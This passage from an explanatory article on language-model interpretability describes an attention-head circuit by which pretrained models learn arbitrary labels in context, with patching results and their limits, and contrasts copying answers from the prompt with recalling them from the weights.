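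For pretrained models, the evidence is only observational. The researchers took 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues' suite and made unnatural variants by transforming the input or the answer. In 11 of 12 models, hidden states for the original tasks moved towards their task vectors as demonstrations accumulated, while those for the variants stayed mostly outside the familiar space. That would be expected if the variants required learning, but a space built from a few tasks could also exclude another familiar task, so distance from it doesn't show that a mapping is new.

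### How a model looks up an arbitrary label

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, returned to pretrained models and arbitrary labels, and traced the computation from the demonstrations to the answer. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In a typical prompt, sentences about good experiences have the label "foo" and those about bad ones have "bar". Nothing in pretraining could have supplied that assignment. The prompts had up to twelve demonstrations, and the circuit works as follows:

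1. At each label, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers look back at the preceding sentence and write its class into the label's hidden state. The state at "foo" then holds both the label and the information that its sentence was positive.
2. At the final arrow, other heads represent the class of the query sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the query's class with the class stored at each label. They copy the labels that match, and later layers help to turn these into scores for the answer.
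4. A gate controls the lookup. It depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. When none has, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy little.
5. About two dozen heads, called brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. This offsets the readers' tendency to favour recent demonstrations.

An attention head uses two vectors from each earlier position. The key helps determine how much attention that position receives, and the value is the content the head retrieves from it. If the account is right, changing a sentence's class should act through the keys at the labels, while swapping the labels should act through the values.

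Gao and Gao tested this by patching between prompts that differed by only one change. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely. These are the results for Qwen3-4B. Some rows use different prompts, so each effect is best compared with its own control.

| Change | Effect on margin (nats) | Control or comparison |
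|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels throughout | −7.18 | – |
| Patch only the values used by eight readers | −2.16 | their keys: +0.56 |
| Change one demonstration's sentence to the other class | −2.87 | another sentence of the same class: +0.08 |
| Patch only the keys used by the eight readers | −0.55 | their values: +0.10 |
| Change the query to the other class | −1.33 | – |
| Patch only two heads that write the query's class | −0.53 | random pairs: less than 0.05 either way |
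| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | 20 random heads: +0.02 |
| Remove 24 brakes | +1.39 | 24 random heads: +0.22 |

The keys and values had separate effects, as predicted, though eight readers accounted for only part of either effect. No single reader was essential. In another experiment, patching the outputs of twenty readers reproduced 60% of the effect of changing a demonstration's class in Qwen, about 45% in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3 (with rare words as labels).

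The first evidence for the gate was that accuracy rose from about 20% with one demonstration per class to 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Extra demonstrations add more than repetition, so Gao and Gao also compared four-demonstration prompts that differed only in whether their labels repeated. From the difference, they derived a direction in the hidden state at the final arrow. Adding this direction to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.95 to 1.75 nats in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the effect was clear only at double strength.

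They also trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic version of the task. When the answer always followed from the demonstrations, the model learned the lookup without developing a gate. When they made the answers unpredictable on prompts without repeated labels, a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. A gate may therefore develop because looking up a label is sometimes wrong.

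#### New labels for old distinctions

Gao and Gao found that the model stored each label with a class and looked the label up later, with no step that resembled fitting a rule. This works only if the model can already represent the class. A simple linear method could not read some distinctions from the hidden state at the arrow, such as those based on a word's third letter or on rules about digits. The models never learned labels for these distinctions, however many demonstrations they received. Writing the missing class into the hidden states by hand raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. This supports Pan and colleagues' suspicion that learning an arbitrary label is partly an advanced form of recognition.

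The same experiments offer an explanation for the effect of model size on flipped labels. Gao and Gao used four distinctions, such as animals against food, and labelled the sentences with fitting words, such as "animal" and "food". Qwen3-4B's margin averaged 5.40 nats over the four. With the two words exchanged, the average was 0.35 in favour of the label that the demonstrations indicated. The sum and difference separate the two influences:

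following the demonstrations = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.9

following the words' meaning = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.5

The second part lay mostly outside the lookup circuit. The margin with flipped labels rose from −0.03 to 1.05 across the four sizes of Qwen3, although even the smallest model had readers, brakes and a working gate. Larger models in this family therefore followed flipped labels better because the balance between existing influences shifted, rather than because a new mechanism appeared.

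#### Limits of the circuit

Gao and Gao restrict their account to short sentences, two classes, and mostly single-token labels. They tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters, and they exclude instruction following and the binding of many classes. Disabling the heads that detect repeated labels changed the gate signal in all three models, but affected the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

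The circuit is also fairly large. Keeping only 79 selected heads and the late feed-forward blocks at the final arrow of Qwen3-4B preserved about 60% of the margin. Matching the intact model took 189 heads, about a sixth of the total. All earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers the lookup but not how the model stores the labels.

Some of their predictions failed. A formula for the readers' attention, fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations, overestimated the attention to matching labels in prompts with eighteen. Amplifying three readers also did not make up for removing the other seventeen, so the seventeen must supply something that the three lack. They had argued instead that the model needs many readers because each has a weak output.

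### Copied answers and recalled answers

This circuit could not complete the prompt about Italy. France, Japan and Italy are all countries, so readers that match by class would find both earlier answers and copy "Paris" or "Tokyo". To answer "Rome", the model has to get the city from its weights.

Copying a stated fact from the prompt can be much easier for a model than applying a rule shown there. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 50 examples that defined invented words. Some examples stated facts, and others showed a rule, such as an operation called "brindlex" on two numbers. With the examples in the prompt, all four models recalled the stated facts perfectly, but they scored between 2% and 66% on a rule that required multiplication.

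The difference is not a pure measure of rule learning, because a model may infer that a word means multiplication and still get the product wrong. Multiplication was also familiar from pretraining, so only its name was new. In a second comparison, which kept the facts constant, Niu and colleagues trained the models on the same examples for 20 steps and then removed the examples from the prompt. The models recalled at most 5% of the facts. A model may therefore copy a fact perfectly from its prompt but be almost unable to recall it from its weights. However, this brief training is very different from pretraining, in which the same capital may appear many times.

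| Task | Is the answer in the prompt? | What the weights must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy → Rome | no | the relation and the city |
| New sentence → foo | yes | the distinction between the classes |
| Disguised review → positive | yes | the distinction between good and bad reviews |
| Stated fact about an invented word | yes | a way to find and copy it |
| Result of "brindlex" on new numbers | no | the operation |
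| Next state in a new Markov chain | usually | a way to count transitions |

Two earlier experiments also suggest that copying and recall are at least partly separate abilities. Şahin and colleagues greatly reduced a model's ability to copy, yet it did better on capitals than the standard model. When Merullo and colleagues removed feed-forward blocks from BLOOM, accuracy fell far more when the model had to change a word from the prompt than when it could copy the word. Neither experiment used arbitrary labels, but they make it risky to assume that a circuit found with "foo" and "bar" also explains answers such as "Paris" and "Rome".

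The difference also affects what a transplanted vector has to contain. A vector taken from a capital prompt doesn't need to contain any city names, because the model can retrieve the right one from its weights. A vector for "foo" and "bar" has to contain both labels and their assignment to the classes, since a prompt with only a query provides neither. That could be one reason Zheng and colleagues' single vectors did so much better on capitals than on arbitrary categories.
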